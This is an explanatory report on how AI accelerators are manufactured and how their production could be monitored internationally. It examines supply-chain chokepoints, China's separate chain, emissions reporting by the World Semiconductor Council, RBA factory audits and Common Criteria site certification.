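# International monitoring of how AI chips are made

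## How AI chips are made and what could be monitored

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. It sits in the same package as fast memory. The best-known designer, the American company Nvidia, owns no chip plants. Factories in Taiwan, South Korea and several other countries make its chips in stages, and at some of those stages one company supplies nearly the whole world.

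International monitoring of chip production means collecting information about chip factories across borders, under rules that companies or states have agreed on. A government may want to know how much computing power exists and who is buying it. A buyer may worry that someone has tampered with the chips, and a labour or environmental group may care about conditions in the plants. Industry bodies, auditors and governments already run schemes that cover parts of the process. What they can find out depends on how the chips are made, so this section describes the production steps first.

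### From design to server

Nvidia's B300, for example, contains two large logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of memory. A die is a single chip cut from a wafer, the round slice of silicon on which a plant makes many chips at once.

**Design.** Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits in software. Other companies hire outside firms to help. The research group Epoch AI lists Broadcom as Google's long-standing partner, and Marvell and Alchip as partners of Amazon's chip unit. This step produces a set of files from which an observer could learn the chip's arithmetic speed, its memory connections and any security functions in the circuitry. Designers guard these files more closely than almost anything else they own, so an outsider would more likely receive a declared summary.

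**Masks.** A foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, then turns the design files into masks. Each mask is a plate carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip, and an advanced chip needs dozens. The biggest foundries make their most advanced masks themselves, while specialist firms in Japan and the United States supply many of the others. Because each mask set is specific to one design, an observer with a register of mask sets could tell which chips a plant is equipped to make, but not how many it makes.

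**Wafer fabrication.** In a plant called a fab, lithography machines use light to print the mask patterns onto the wafer, and other machines etch and fill them, layer upon layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company plans to raise output of its most important machines by roughly 30% in each of the next two years.

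TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes the B300's logic dies and has about 90% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity. Epoch AI uses a range of 85% to 95% because the usual figure may include an older generation of chips. An observer at the fab could record the serial number and location of each EUV machine, the wafers that enter and leave, the mask set in use, and the yield, which is the share of dies on a wafer that work. One wafer gives dozens of usable accelerator dies. Reliably calculating the number of chips from wafer counts and yield is a separate problem.

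Lower figures for TSMC's share measure different markets. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5% of contract chipmakers' revenue from chips of every generation, with Samsung at 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC at 5.4%. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects TSMC to have 44% for the year of a broader market that includes companies that make their own chips. The 90% figure is the relevant one for AI accelerators, but it doesn't amount to a monopoly. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) points out that Intel and Samsung both had chips of the newest, 2-nanometre generation on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did. Those chips were processors for laptops and phones.

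**Memory.** High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the logic dies to shorten the distance data travels. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix of South Korea at 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and the American company Micron at 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The order can change quickly, since Samsung had only 15% a year earlier. An observer could record how many stacks leave each plant and who receives them. Because each accelerator design uses a fixed number of stacks, these records would give a rough count of accelerators, separate from the one based on logic wafers.

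**Advanced packaging** joins the logic dies and the HBM into one working unit. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of dense wiring, and virtually all high-end accelerators use it. Intel's competing method is EMIB. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that the current version of CoWoS will stay the main choice for AI chips until 2028 (蘇, 2026, *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？*). Some of the work is moving to outside packaging and testing companies (OSATs), notably ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States. TSMC has signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Wang, 2026, *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand*).

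TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so outsiders estimate it in wafers, each of which carries a number of packages. Epoch AI estimates from industry reports that capacity will be 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. IDC gives a TSMC target of 125,000. On the demand side, Wallstreetcn's *谁在抢CoWoS？* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of 1.384 million wafers for all of 2026, or about 115,000 a month, with 780,000 of the total going to Nvidia. The highest capacity figure is almost 40% above the lowest, a wide margin for what is probably the most informative number in the supply chain. An observer with access to the packaging lines could count the wafers directly.

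**Testing and server assembly.** Workers test the dies on the wafer, then test the finished package. Epoch AI estimates that the first test and cutting the wafer take one to four weeks, and that packaging, final assembly and final testing take about eight more. The final test is a natural place to record a serial number for each working unit and to account for the failures. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese companies with plants in several countries, then mount the units on boards and build the boards into racks. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 units. An observer at this stage could match serial numbers to a rack, and the rack to a buyer and an address.

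### Where the chain is narrow

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration makes production monitoring feasible. With one maker of EUV machines, one dominant foundry and packager, and three HBM suppliers, inspectors could follow every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a controlled facility. This would create a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each chip. The paper considers only technical feasibility and leaves out law, commercial secrecy and sovereignty, any of which could stop such a scheme before it starts.

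Some of the narrow points would be more useful to monitor than others. The four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Most of the rest went into phones, computers and network equipment. The same four companies took roughly 80–85% of CoWoS capacity after TSMC expanded it, and nearly all HBM in the second half of 2025. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put their share of packaging above 90% for 2025, so these figures are uncertain, but the contrast with logic is too large for that to matter. An inspector in a leading-edge fab would mostly see chips unrelated to AI, while an inspector on a CoWoS line would mostly see AI accelerators, with logic and memory arriving at the same place.

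This may not last. AI's share of leading-edge wafers should grow as Nvidia's next chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, so monitoring the fabs would reveal more about AI chip production. But every packaging contract that goes to another company adds a site to monitor. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which manufacturing is concentrated enough to allow controls on AI hardware is getting shorter, while some of the technology for those controls is still years away.

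### The Chinese chain

China has a second production chain, which a monitoring scheme built around TSMC and its suppliers would miss. Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators, SMIC makes the logic dies, and CXMT and the smaller XMC make memory. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC prints fine patterns with repeated passes on older equipment, which takes longer and yields fewer working dies. Tom's Hardware reported that JP Morgan analysts estimate around eight months from starting a wafer to finishing an Ascend processor, compared with three for similar TSMC processes. On that estimate, a count of finished chips would lag activity in the fab by most of a year.

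China's AI chip supply chain is small, especially when measured in computing power rather than number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or at most 6% allowing for the estimate's uncertainty. Other Chinese designers add to the country's output. Cambricon, for example, is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, if it can get enough manufacturing capacity at SMIC and enough memory.

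Memory is what holds the chain back. Epoch AI breaks Huawei's 1.5 million units down by where their memory comes from:

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 accelerators | Estimated units |
|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the units depend on foreign memory, so the Chinese supply chain is not fully separate, and good records at South Korean memory plants would have revealed part of it. Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, as American controls were closing that market. Half the units contain no HBM, so an agreement that identified AI chips by their HBM would miss them.

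The Chinese HBM row is the least certain. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes production of an advanced type only in small quantities. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume as late as November 2026, but that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Outsiders do not know for certain which plant makes this main component of China's leading accelerator.

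It is also unclear which plants Huawei runs. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers of advanced chips a month in 2026, and said Huawei was building its own fabs. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?*, repeated claims that Huawei controls at least 11 fabs behind state-owned fronts. Huawei denies this, and the evidence is second-hand.

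The Chinese supply chain's present share is a poor guide to how much it will matter later. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be a small fraction of Nvidia's output that year, but more than half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

### Four kinds of production practice

Here, a production practice means any feature of how chips are made that someone could check. The records available along the production chain contain information about four different kinds of practice.

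| Kind of practice | A claim to check | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and customer | The plant packaged 40,000 accelerators in March for two named buyers | Wafer logs, memory deliveries, test results and shipping papers that agree with one another |
| Design features | The chip contains the declared security circuit and no undeclared one | Design files, masks, laboratory examination of finished chips |
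| Site security | Nobody can take dies or copy masks without leaving a trace | Visits, access logs, scrap records, trial break-ins |
| Workers and environment | Staff work legal hours; the plant destroys its waste gases | Pay records and private interviews; gas purchases and measurements at the exhaust |

Evidence about how many AI chips a plant makes rarely helps inspectors check what is inside them, or the reverse. Inspectors could count every accelerator and still miss a hidden circuit, while a laboratory could examine every transistor in one chip without learning whether the plant made a thousand or a million. The tasks also require different skills, since someone trained to interview night-shift workers will not be able to read a mask. Some kinds of monitoring expose more sensitive information than others. Yields and customer lists are commercially sensitive, and design files are even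 more so, but a plant discloses comparatively little by reporting its yearly gas emissions.

### Best practice, monitoring and independent verification

Best practice here means a way of working that a group has written down and agreed to treat as its standard. It need not be the best possible way, and is often just what all the members could accept. Monitoring means collecting information about a practice, whoever supplies it, including the plant itself. Independent verification means having that information checked by someone the producer neither employs nor controls. Ansari makes a similar distinction for the use of chips between detecting what they are doing and proving that a claim about them is true, and treats enforcement as a further function.

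Suppose a group of packaging companies agrees to crush every accelerator that fails its final test and log the serial number, so that nobody can repair and sell the rejects. The written rule is the best practice. Monitoring consists of the plants telling the group each month how many units they crushed. If a plant reports 900 and no outsider checks, the group has only the plant's word that the figure is correct. Independent verification begins when an inspector whom the plant does not pay or choose compares the test machine's list of failures with the log, then inspects the scrap.

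## The World Semiconductor Council's agreement on fluorinated gas emissions

Since 1999, the World Semiconductor Council has run an international scheme to monitor the fluorinated gases that chip plants release. The council is a joint body of the industry associations of China, Taiwan, Europe, Japan, Korea and the United States. Companies that design or make AI chips take part. At the council's June 2026 meeting in Geneva, Cliff Hou of TSMC led the Taiwanese delegation, Hyouk Woo Kwon of Samsung the Korean one and Lisa Su of AMD the American one (World Semiconductor Council, 2026). A year earlier, during the dispute over export controls, Nanxiang Chen of the Chinese memory maker YMTC chaired the council's meeting in Qingdao, China (World Semiconductor Council, 2025).

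### What the gases do

Fabs use fluorinated gases for etching and cleaning. In etching, a machine turns a gas such as tetrafluoromethane (CF4) into a plasma, and the fluorine removes the material that the printed pattern leaves exposed. In cleaning, fluorine removes residue from the chambers where machines deposit new layers. Some of the gas never reacts, and it leaves through the exhaust unless the plant destroys it. Bartos and Burton, in *PFC, HFC, NF3 and SF6 Emissions from Semiconductor Manufacturing*, list seven gases in wide use. The industry often calls them all perfluorinated compounds (PFCs), although two of them, nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) and sulphur hexafluoride, contain no carbon.

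These gases trap a lot of heat and last a very long time. An, Prinn and colleagues (2024) report in *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* that CF4 has a lifetime of 50,000 years and a warming effect 7,380 times that of the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. They give figures of 10,000 years and 12,400 times for hexafluoroethane (C2F6). The quantities are small, though, and Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Aluminum, Semiconductor Industries Quantified for the First Time* puts the total warming from these two gases at 0.3% of that from carbon dioxide.

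A fab can switch to another gas or fit abatement equipment, which breaks down leftover gas before it reaches the air. Switching is easier for cleaning than for etching. Semiconductor Engineering's *More Than Just Carbon Dioxide* explains that the carbon in CF4 forms a polymer that helps control the shape of the etched feature, so a carbon-free gas is a poor substitute.

### Three goals with three yardsticks

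In April 1999 the council's members announced that by the end of 2010 they would cut PFC emissions to at least 10% below the 1995 level. Korean and Taiwanese plants had used almost none of these gases in 1995, so a cut from that level would have kept them from using ordinary production methods. According to *International Activities*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency, the members let Korea measure its cut from 1997, and Taiwan from the average of 1997 and 1999. China joined in 2006 and began negotiating its own goal. By then the members' companies made more than 90% of the world's chips.

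The industry met the 2010 target mainly by replacing PFCs with NF3 in chamber cleaning, according to Semiconductor Engineering. NF3 is also a strong greenhouse gas, but it breaks down more readily in the machine, so less of it escapes. For 2011 to 2020, the council switched to measuring emissions per square centimetre of wafer. It aimed for 30% below the 2010 level and expected to reach that target by applying best practices in new fabs.

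The current goal dates from 2022 and uses yet another measure, a "PFC reduction rate" of 85% by 2030, against a baseline of 82.6% in 2022. The goal as worded includes no formula, but the most plausible reading is that the rate is the share of potential emissions that fabs prevent in a given year. It can't be a cut measured from 2022, because the rate was already 82.6% that year. It is also unlikely to be a cut from an earlier year's total, since *Semiconductor Emission Explorer* (Semenova, 2025) found that the total direct emissions reported by 28 large chip makers rose from 15.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2015 to 18.9 million in 2023.

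On that reading, the goal is modest. Fabs would release 15% of their potential emissions instead of 17.4%, a cut of about 14% for the same gas use. If gas use grew by more than 16%, total emissions would rise even if the industry met its goal. World wafer capacity grew by about 10% between 2021 and 2023, according to Semenova's figures. If gas use rose at the same pace, it would cancel the improvement in about three years.

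Another industry group, the Semiconductor Climate Consortium, has a non-binding aim to cut direct emissions to 43% below the 2019 level by 2030. This aim is easier to interpret, and growth in production makes it harder to reach, whereas the council's rate does not account for growth. Because the council has changed the measures it uses, its three goals also cannot simply be combined to show how far emissions have fallen since 1995.

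### Writing and revising the best practice

The council compiles its own best practices document and expects members to reach the 2030 goal by following it, so the companies that have to follow the standard also write it, through their associations. The 2011 goal emphasized new fabs because a company can plan space and pipework for abatement in a new building, while in an old fab it has to fit the equipment around running machines.

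Good practice changes as engineers learn more about the chemistry. Semiconductor Digest describes two newly identified ways in which fabs accidentally produce CF4, one of the longest-lived greenhouse gases. CF4 can form during the cleaning of deposition chambers. It can also form in equipment installed to destroy greenhouse gases, if that equipment burns fuel mixed with the waste gas, because fluorine reacts with the hydrocarbons in the fuel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, has since added both mechanisms to its rules for calculating emissions.

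Governments meet the council every year at the Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS), where the council presents data and makes requests. In a joint statement, the World Semiconductor Council (2024) reported that the industry had stopped all intentional use of PFOA, a persistent toxic chemical, in lithography and etching, and no longer needed its exemption under the UN's Stockholm Convention. It also asked governments to keep exempting chip plants from limits on hydrofluorocarbons, for which the industry knows no substitute in some processes. A record of voluntary cuts is useful in such negotiations, which probably helps explain why companies keep taking part in a scheme that has no penalties.

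### From the gas cylinder to the published total

Fabs calculate their emissions; they do not, as a rule, measure them at the exhaust. The council's members have agreed to use the IPCC's 2019 rules, at a level of detail called Tier 2c. A company starts with the weight of each gas it used, split by type of process and by wafer size. It then applies standard factors:

emissions = gas used × (1 − *U*) × (1 − *a* × *d*)

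Here *U* is the share of the gas the process consumes, *a* is the share that goes to machines with abatement, and *d* is the share that the abatement destroys. The company calculates the by-product gases in a similar way, adds them, and multiplies each gas by its warming value.

Suppose a fab uses 1,000 kg of CF4, the process consumes 40% of it, 80% of the gas goes to machines with abatement, and the abatement destroys 95% of what reaches it. The chambers emit 600 kg, of which the fab releases 144 kg, equivalent to about 1,060 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the abatement destroys only 80% of what reaches it, the fab releases 216 kg, or 50% more, but its purchase records are the same.

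Because the formula for the reduction rate is missing, it is unclear whether the fab in the same example meets the 2030 goal. The fab has prevented about 86% of potential emissions when measured against the gas it bought, which would meet the goal, but that falls to 76%, well short of the goal, when measured against the gas that would have escaped without abatement.

Changes in method also affect the reported totals. Reported emissions fell in 2022, the baseline year for the 2030 goal, and the World Semiconductor Council attributed the fall partly to companies' efforts and partly to the new IPCC method, without saying how much each contributed. For 2024 data, the council adopted newer global warming potentials, which change the totals in carbon dioxide equivalent even if fabs emit the same amount of each gas. In its 2026 statement, the council calls Tier 2c data an "objective", which suggests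 that some members do not supply it yet.

The council reports how much gas the plants used, how much they emitted and the trend in the reduction rate, combining the figures for all six associations. The totals include fabs that member companies run outside the six regions, under the heading "Rest of World". The council's promise to publish has become weaker each year. In 2024 it said it would publish progress "on an annual basis", in 2025 it wrote "periodically", and in 2026 it only "aims to share" the figures. The change may make no practical difference, but it leaves outsiders with a weaker commitment to hold the council to.

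These totals do not include figures for single companies. The members are competitors who could use detailed data about each other's plants to coordinate production, so an antitrust lawyer attends the whole of every annual meeting. Trade secrecy is another obstacle, because a competitor could use a breakdown of gas use by process and wafer size to estimate roughly how busy a fab is and learn something about its recipes. An inspector interested in AI chips could learn much the same, so aggregation removes the detail that could have made emissions data useful for cross-checking production.

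Many companies publish yearly totals in their own sustainability reports. Semenova looked for such data from 59 chip makers, each with capacity for more than 100,000 wafers a month, and found usable figures for 28 of them, which together have 68% of world capacity. The three HBM makers, Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix, accounted for 47% of the direct emissions in 2023. The 28 companies' combined emissions peaked at 27.2 million tonnes in 2021, and Semenova attributes the 30% fall over the next two years to idle capacity in a downturn and better abatement. She concludes that gaps and inconsistent methods make a reliable evaluation "nearly impossible". ISO's international standard *Stationary source emissions* (2024) sets out a common method for reporting emissions from a plant, a company or a whole group. Companies could use it to produce comparable figures for each plant if they agreed to release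 them.

The council has begun to collect other data in the same way. By June 2026 it had gathered 2024 water recycling rates from five associations as a trial of the reporting form, and it was collecting 2025 rates and water consumption per unit of wafer area. Five associations had also supplied combined safety and health data, and the council planned to present the 2025 results to governments in October 2026. It is also working on figures for greenhouse gas emissions from the electricity that plants buy, which its PFC goal leaves out. Semenova's 28 companies reported 38.9 million tonnes of these indirect emissions in 2023, about twice their direct emissions.

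### Checking the totals from the air

The greenhouse gas section of the 2026 statement does not provide for an outside auditor or plant visits. Auditors do visit chip factories under other schemes, mostly to look at working conditions. Companies supply the data, their associations add it up, and governments receive the result, so in the terms used earlier this is monitoring without independent verification.

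Atmospheric scientists can estimate emissions without entering a plant, which partly substitutes for inspections. A measuring station records small rises in a gas's concentration when the wind comes from an industrial region. Researchers run a weather model backwards to find where the air has been, then work out which pattern of emissions best fits the readings. An and colleagues used nine stations across China and traced the air back 30 days.

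Such estimates have long exceeded the reported figures. Scripps Institution of Oceanography describes an earlier finding that reported PFC emissions accounted for only half of those observed in the atmosphere between 2002 and 2010. PV Tech's *NASA warns increase in nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) in atmosphere* reports that the atmosphere held 4,200 tonnes of NF3 in 2006, while earlier estimates had put the amount below 1,200 tonnes. Guo and Fang (2024) make the fullest comparison in *Revealing the global emission gaps for fully fluorinated greenhouse gases*, which sets published atmospheric studies beside three official inventories. The table combines some of their numbers with An and colleagues' results for China.

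| Gas, place and year | Estimate from air measurements | Reported or inventory figure |
|---|---|---|
| NF3, world, 2020 | 68 million tonnes CO2 equivalent | 9.9 million (EPA inventory) |
| PFCs in the strict sense, world, 2020 | 167 million tonnes CO2 equivalent | 57 million (EPA inventory) |
| CF4, China, 2012–2021 | rising from 4,700 to 8,300 tonnes a year | 34–41% of the air estimate (official reports, years available) |
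| C2F6, China, 2011–2021 | rising from 740 to 1,320 tonnes a year | 23–28% of the air estimate (official reports, years available) |
| CF4, Japan, 2017–2019 | 263–647 tonnes a year | 175 tonnes a year |
| NF3, Japan, 2014 | 750 ± 332 tonnes | 20–65 tonnes |
| NF3, Japan, 2015 | 110 ± 390 tonnes | 22–33 tonnes |

These national inventories include every source of a gas in a country, so they test the council's own totals only indirectly. Much of the gap is unrelated to chips, because aluminium smelters produce CF4 and C2F6 as by-products and also reported them poorly. According to *Top-down Validation of Global and East Asian Emissions of Tetrafluoromethane and Hexaflurorethane*, the aluminium industry's figures for CF4 matched emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements until 2005, but were then about 2,800 tonnes a year too low.

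Aluminium smelters emit CF4 and C2F6 in different proportions from chip and display plants, so researchers can estimate each industry's share. Kim (2014) derived these proportions from air measurements. Smelters release less than 0.1 tonnes of C2F6 for each tonne of CF4, while chip and display plants release more than 0.4. An and colleagues found ratios near 0.1 in western China, where smelting has expanded, and an average of 0.28 in the east, where smelters and chip plants are both common. The worldwide ratio was between 0.15 and 0.18. If the two industries' ratios were exactly 0.1 and 0.4, chip and display plants would emit roughly 17–27% of the world's CF4 and about half of its C2F6. Aluminium can therefore account for most of the missing CF4, but much less of the missing C2F6.

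Smelters don't emit NF3. Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions*, estimate that world emissions of the gas rose from 1,930 tonnes in 2015 to 3,380 in 2021, with East Asia responsible for about 73% of the increase. Chip makers adopted NF3 to meet their 2010 target, but makers of flat screens and solar cells use it too, and air measurements don't show which of the three industries emitted it. Weng, An and colleagues (2024), in *Nitrogen Trifluoride Emissions in China from 2017 to 2021*, found large emissions around the Pearl and Yangtze deltas and in Hubei, which all have established chip industries, and also in three northern provinces.

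Missing reports account for another part of the gap. China and South Korea count as developing countries under the UN climate convention and do not have to submit yearly figures for NF3. Chip plants outside the council could also contribute. If they made a tenth of the world's chips and had no emission controls, they could emit up to nearly two thirds as much as the council's members, which prevent 82.6% of their own emissions. Even under this extreme assumption, the added emissions would fall far short of explaining the sevenfold gap in NF3.

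Japan is a better test of the council's members because it reports every year. In *Emissions of Tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and Hexafluoroethane (C2F6) From East Asia*, Kim and colleagues (2021) found significantly higher emissions from Japan and South Korea than the reported data implied. They suggest that the chip industry may overestimate how well its abatement works, which is the factor *d* in the formula above. In *Comparative Analysis of F-GHGs Emission Estimates*, Jeong and Lee (2026) reach the opposite conclusion for South Korea. They measured gases inside plants there and argue that the IPCC's 2006 standard factors, which the country still uses, overstate emissions. However, they chose plants with advanced abatement, and the council now uses the 2019 factors. Both findings could be true if the best plants emit less than the standard factors predict and many others emit more.

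Air measurements can reveal that an inventory is missing most of a gas, but they are too coarse to check the council's present goal. Moving from 82.6% to 85% would cut emissions per unit of gas by 14%, while Liu and colleagues' world total for NF3 has an uncertainty of 18% either way. Separating the emissions of chip plants from those of screen and solar cell plants would add more uncertainty. Estimates for a single country are less certain still. The Japanese figures in the table show a large discrepancy in 2014 and none the researchers could be sure of in 2015. Checking the 85% figure would require purchase records and exhaust measurements from the plants.

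## Outside auditors in electronics and chip factories

The World Semiconductor Council publishes its members' gas emissions without sending anyone to check them, but other schemes do inspect plants. Electronics companies have auditors examine working conditions and pollution controls at their own and their suppliers' factories. Companies that sell chips for passports and bank cards have laboratories inspect the security of the fabs. In both cases, the inspector usually works for a private firm, and the company being inspected often pays.

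### The Responsible Business Alliance

The Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), founded in 2004, is an association of companies that writes a code of conduct on labour, safety, the environment and ethics. It had 256 core members at the end of 2024, according to its *RBA 2024 Annual Report*. Its July 2025 member list includes most of the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia, AMD, TSMC, Intel and Amkor are full members, and Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron, ASML and Huawei are regular members. Huawei's suppliers SMIC and CXMT are not on the list.

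A company's membership level in the Responsible Business Alliance determines whether it must admit auditors. According to the alliance, regular members must accept audits that other members request and resolve the most serious findings. Affiliates must publicly commit to the alliance's code and complete a self-assessment questionnaire. The packaging company ASE is on the member list but is neither a full nor a regular member, so its membership doesn't require it to admit auditors, although a customer could still insist on an audit.

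The alliance revises the code every three years, after about a year of consultation with members and outside groups (the Responsible Business Alliance's *Code of Conduct* page describes the process). The current version took effect in January 2024. The companies that have to follow the standard control the body that writes it, as with the gas scheme. All eleven directors named in the 2024 annual report worked for members, including AMD, Amazon and Microsoft. The code also borrows from outside standards, such as those of the International Labour Organization. Where the code, local law and a customer's requirements differ, a factory has to follow the strictest.

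### What happens in an audit

The main audit of the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA) is the Validated Assessment Program (VAP). The RBA approves the auditing firms but does not inspect factories itself. A customer, the RBA or the factory can request an audit. The RBA then invites bids from approved firms and picks one, according to its *VAP Audit Process*. The request form names who will pay, which can be the factory, even though the factory does not choose the auditor.

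A visit usually lasts two to five days, according to the Responsible Business Alliance's *Validated Assessment Program (VAP)* page. The alliance's *Profile* of the full audit describes the procedure in detail. One auditor spends four to eight hours walking through the site, looking at machine guards, fire exits, chemical stores and the equipment that treats exhaust gases. Others read at least a year of working-hours records and two years of payroll. They also interview a sample of workers in private, for about ten minutes individually or twenty in a group. Comparing these sources can expose false records, for example when the payroll shows 48-hour weeks but night-shift workers describe 70-hour ones.

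Auditors may see only part of what happens in a chip plant. A factory can ask to leave out a secret production area if the customer's head office confirms the reason in writing, although the auditors still interview the people who work there. Photographs must not focus on products, and the report must leave out detailed process steps. The standard also concentrates on hourly workers and excludes most professional staff, such as engineers. An auditor could spend a week in a plant that packages AI accelerators without learning how many it makes. These limits probably make the scheme easier for chip companies to accept, since their competitors belong to the same alliance.

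The auditors grade each problem, and the grade sets the timetable for correcting it:

| Grade | What it means | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Imminent danger to people, the site or its surroundings, or a grave ethical breach | Usually 30 days from discovery |
| Major | A breach of law, a systemic failure, or a problem affecting at least 20% of the sample | 180 days from the final report, as guidance |
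| Minor | A one-off problem, or one affecting less than 20% of the sample | 270 days from the final report |
| Risk of non-conformance | The site meets the minimum but will probably slip below it | 270 days from the final report, as guidance |

After a priority finding, the lead auditor alerts a quality manager within an hour, the factory's listed customers hear about it within a day, and the factory must have temporary protection in place within two days. Factories get much longer to fix some common problems, and can have 180 days to reduce excessive working hours.

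Only another audit can close a finding, so a factory can't do it by sending in a plan or photographs. The alliance requires this second audit only for priority findings. For major and minor findings, the factory or a customer has to request it, so a breach of labour law graded "major" could stay open if neither does.

According to the Responsible Business Alliance's *How to Download the VAP Full Report*, the finished report goes to the factory, the customers it has listed and its established trading partners on the alliance's database. If the factory is not a member, the alliance holds back the report until the invoice is paid. The public does not normally see the report, though some companies publish documents themselves. Intel, for example, offers one for its assembly and test plant in Ho Chi Minh City.

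Auditors carried out 2,136 of these audits in 2024, including specialist ones, up from 1,958 the year before. China accounted for 45%, Taiwan and Vietnam for 8% each, and Japan for 6%. South Korea, home of the two largest HBM makers, was not among the eight places with the most audits. The alliance does not say how many of the audited sites were chip plants, and its members also include car makers, retailers and a toy company.

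### Auditing the smelters

A chip contains small amounts of metals such as tungsten, tantalum and gold, and armed groups have profited from mining some of them. A chip company can't visit every mine, so the Responsible Minerals Initiative, which members of the alliance and another industry group founded in 2008, concentrates on smelters and refiners. Ore from many mines comes together there, and once the metal has been melted, its origin is hard to trace. Auditors examine how the smelter checks its sources. The same reasoning favours monitoring AI chips at the packaging line.

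The Responsible Business Alliance reports that the initiative arranged 180 smelter and refiner assessments in 2024, and that 142 participants met the standard that year. About 40% of the assessed sites passed without a correction plan. The initiative also accepted 61 sites because they had been assessed under other bodies' schemes, including 48 assessed by the London gold market's association. Those refiners did not need a second audit covering much the same questions.

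Buyers that are members contribute to a fund that covers the whole cost of a first assessment for smelters in financial need, and up to 75% of the cost of later ones. In 2024 the fund paid more than $422,000 for 38 first assessments, one reassessment and 34 reviews of corrections, an average of about $5,800 each.

### Security certificates for chip plants

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A company that wants a product certified, such as a passport chip, hires a licensed laboratory to evaluate it. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue the certificate. In Germany this body is the federal cybersecurity office, the BSI.

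At the higher levels of assurance, the evaluation covers the sites where the chip is designed and made as well as the chip itself. A sound design offers little protection if someone can copy the masks or swap dies on the way to the packaging plant. European certification bodies and the smart card industry have therefore agreed on a document called Minimum Site Security Requirements. An auditor applying it in a fab checks the fences, alarms and locked zones, how the company vets its staff, and whether the network holding design data is separate from the office network. In a packaging plant, much of the work is checking how the plant destroys scrap, how it protects shipments to the next site, and whether it can account for every die, including rejects.

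An audited plant has to keep the kind of records that would be needed to count AI chips. However, the auditor's job is to confirm that the plant's accounts are in order, and the totals stay with the plant. A government that wanted production figures would have to negotiate for them separately.

A passport chip may pass through a design office, a mask shop, a fab, a test house and a packaging plant. If every product evaluation included a visit to every site, a foundry with twenty customers could receive twenty groups of auditors asking the same questions. Site certification avoids this by having a laboratory audit the plant once. Evaluators of later products rely on the result, normally for two years, after checking that it covers everything their product needs. The BSI has certified GlobalFoundries' fab in Dresden this way. That fab makes older generations of chips, not leading-edge AI accelerators,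 but the method does not depend on the generation.

The European Union's voluntary certification scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and replaced the separate national schemes. Its technical rules for smart cards and similar devices include the Minimum Site Security Requirements. Each member state must recognise certificates issued in any other.

Recognition is much more limited outside Europe. More than 30 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. They accept one another's certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels, unless the product follows a jointly agreed security profile. The standard's requirements for security at the development and production site begin at the third level, so members have mostly not agreed to trust one another's factory inspections. Taiwan and China are outside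 the arrangement. A European laboratory can still inspect a Taiwanese fab with the owner's consent, but Taiwan's government has no part in recognising the result.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who hopes for more work from a factory has a reason to go easy on it. Two studies from outside the chip industry give some idea of how much this matters.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of them had visited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. The study was observational, so suppliers that pay for their own audits might have fewer reported violations because they run better factories.

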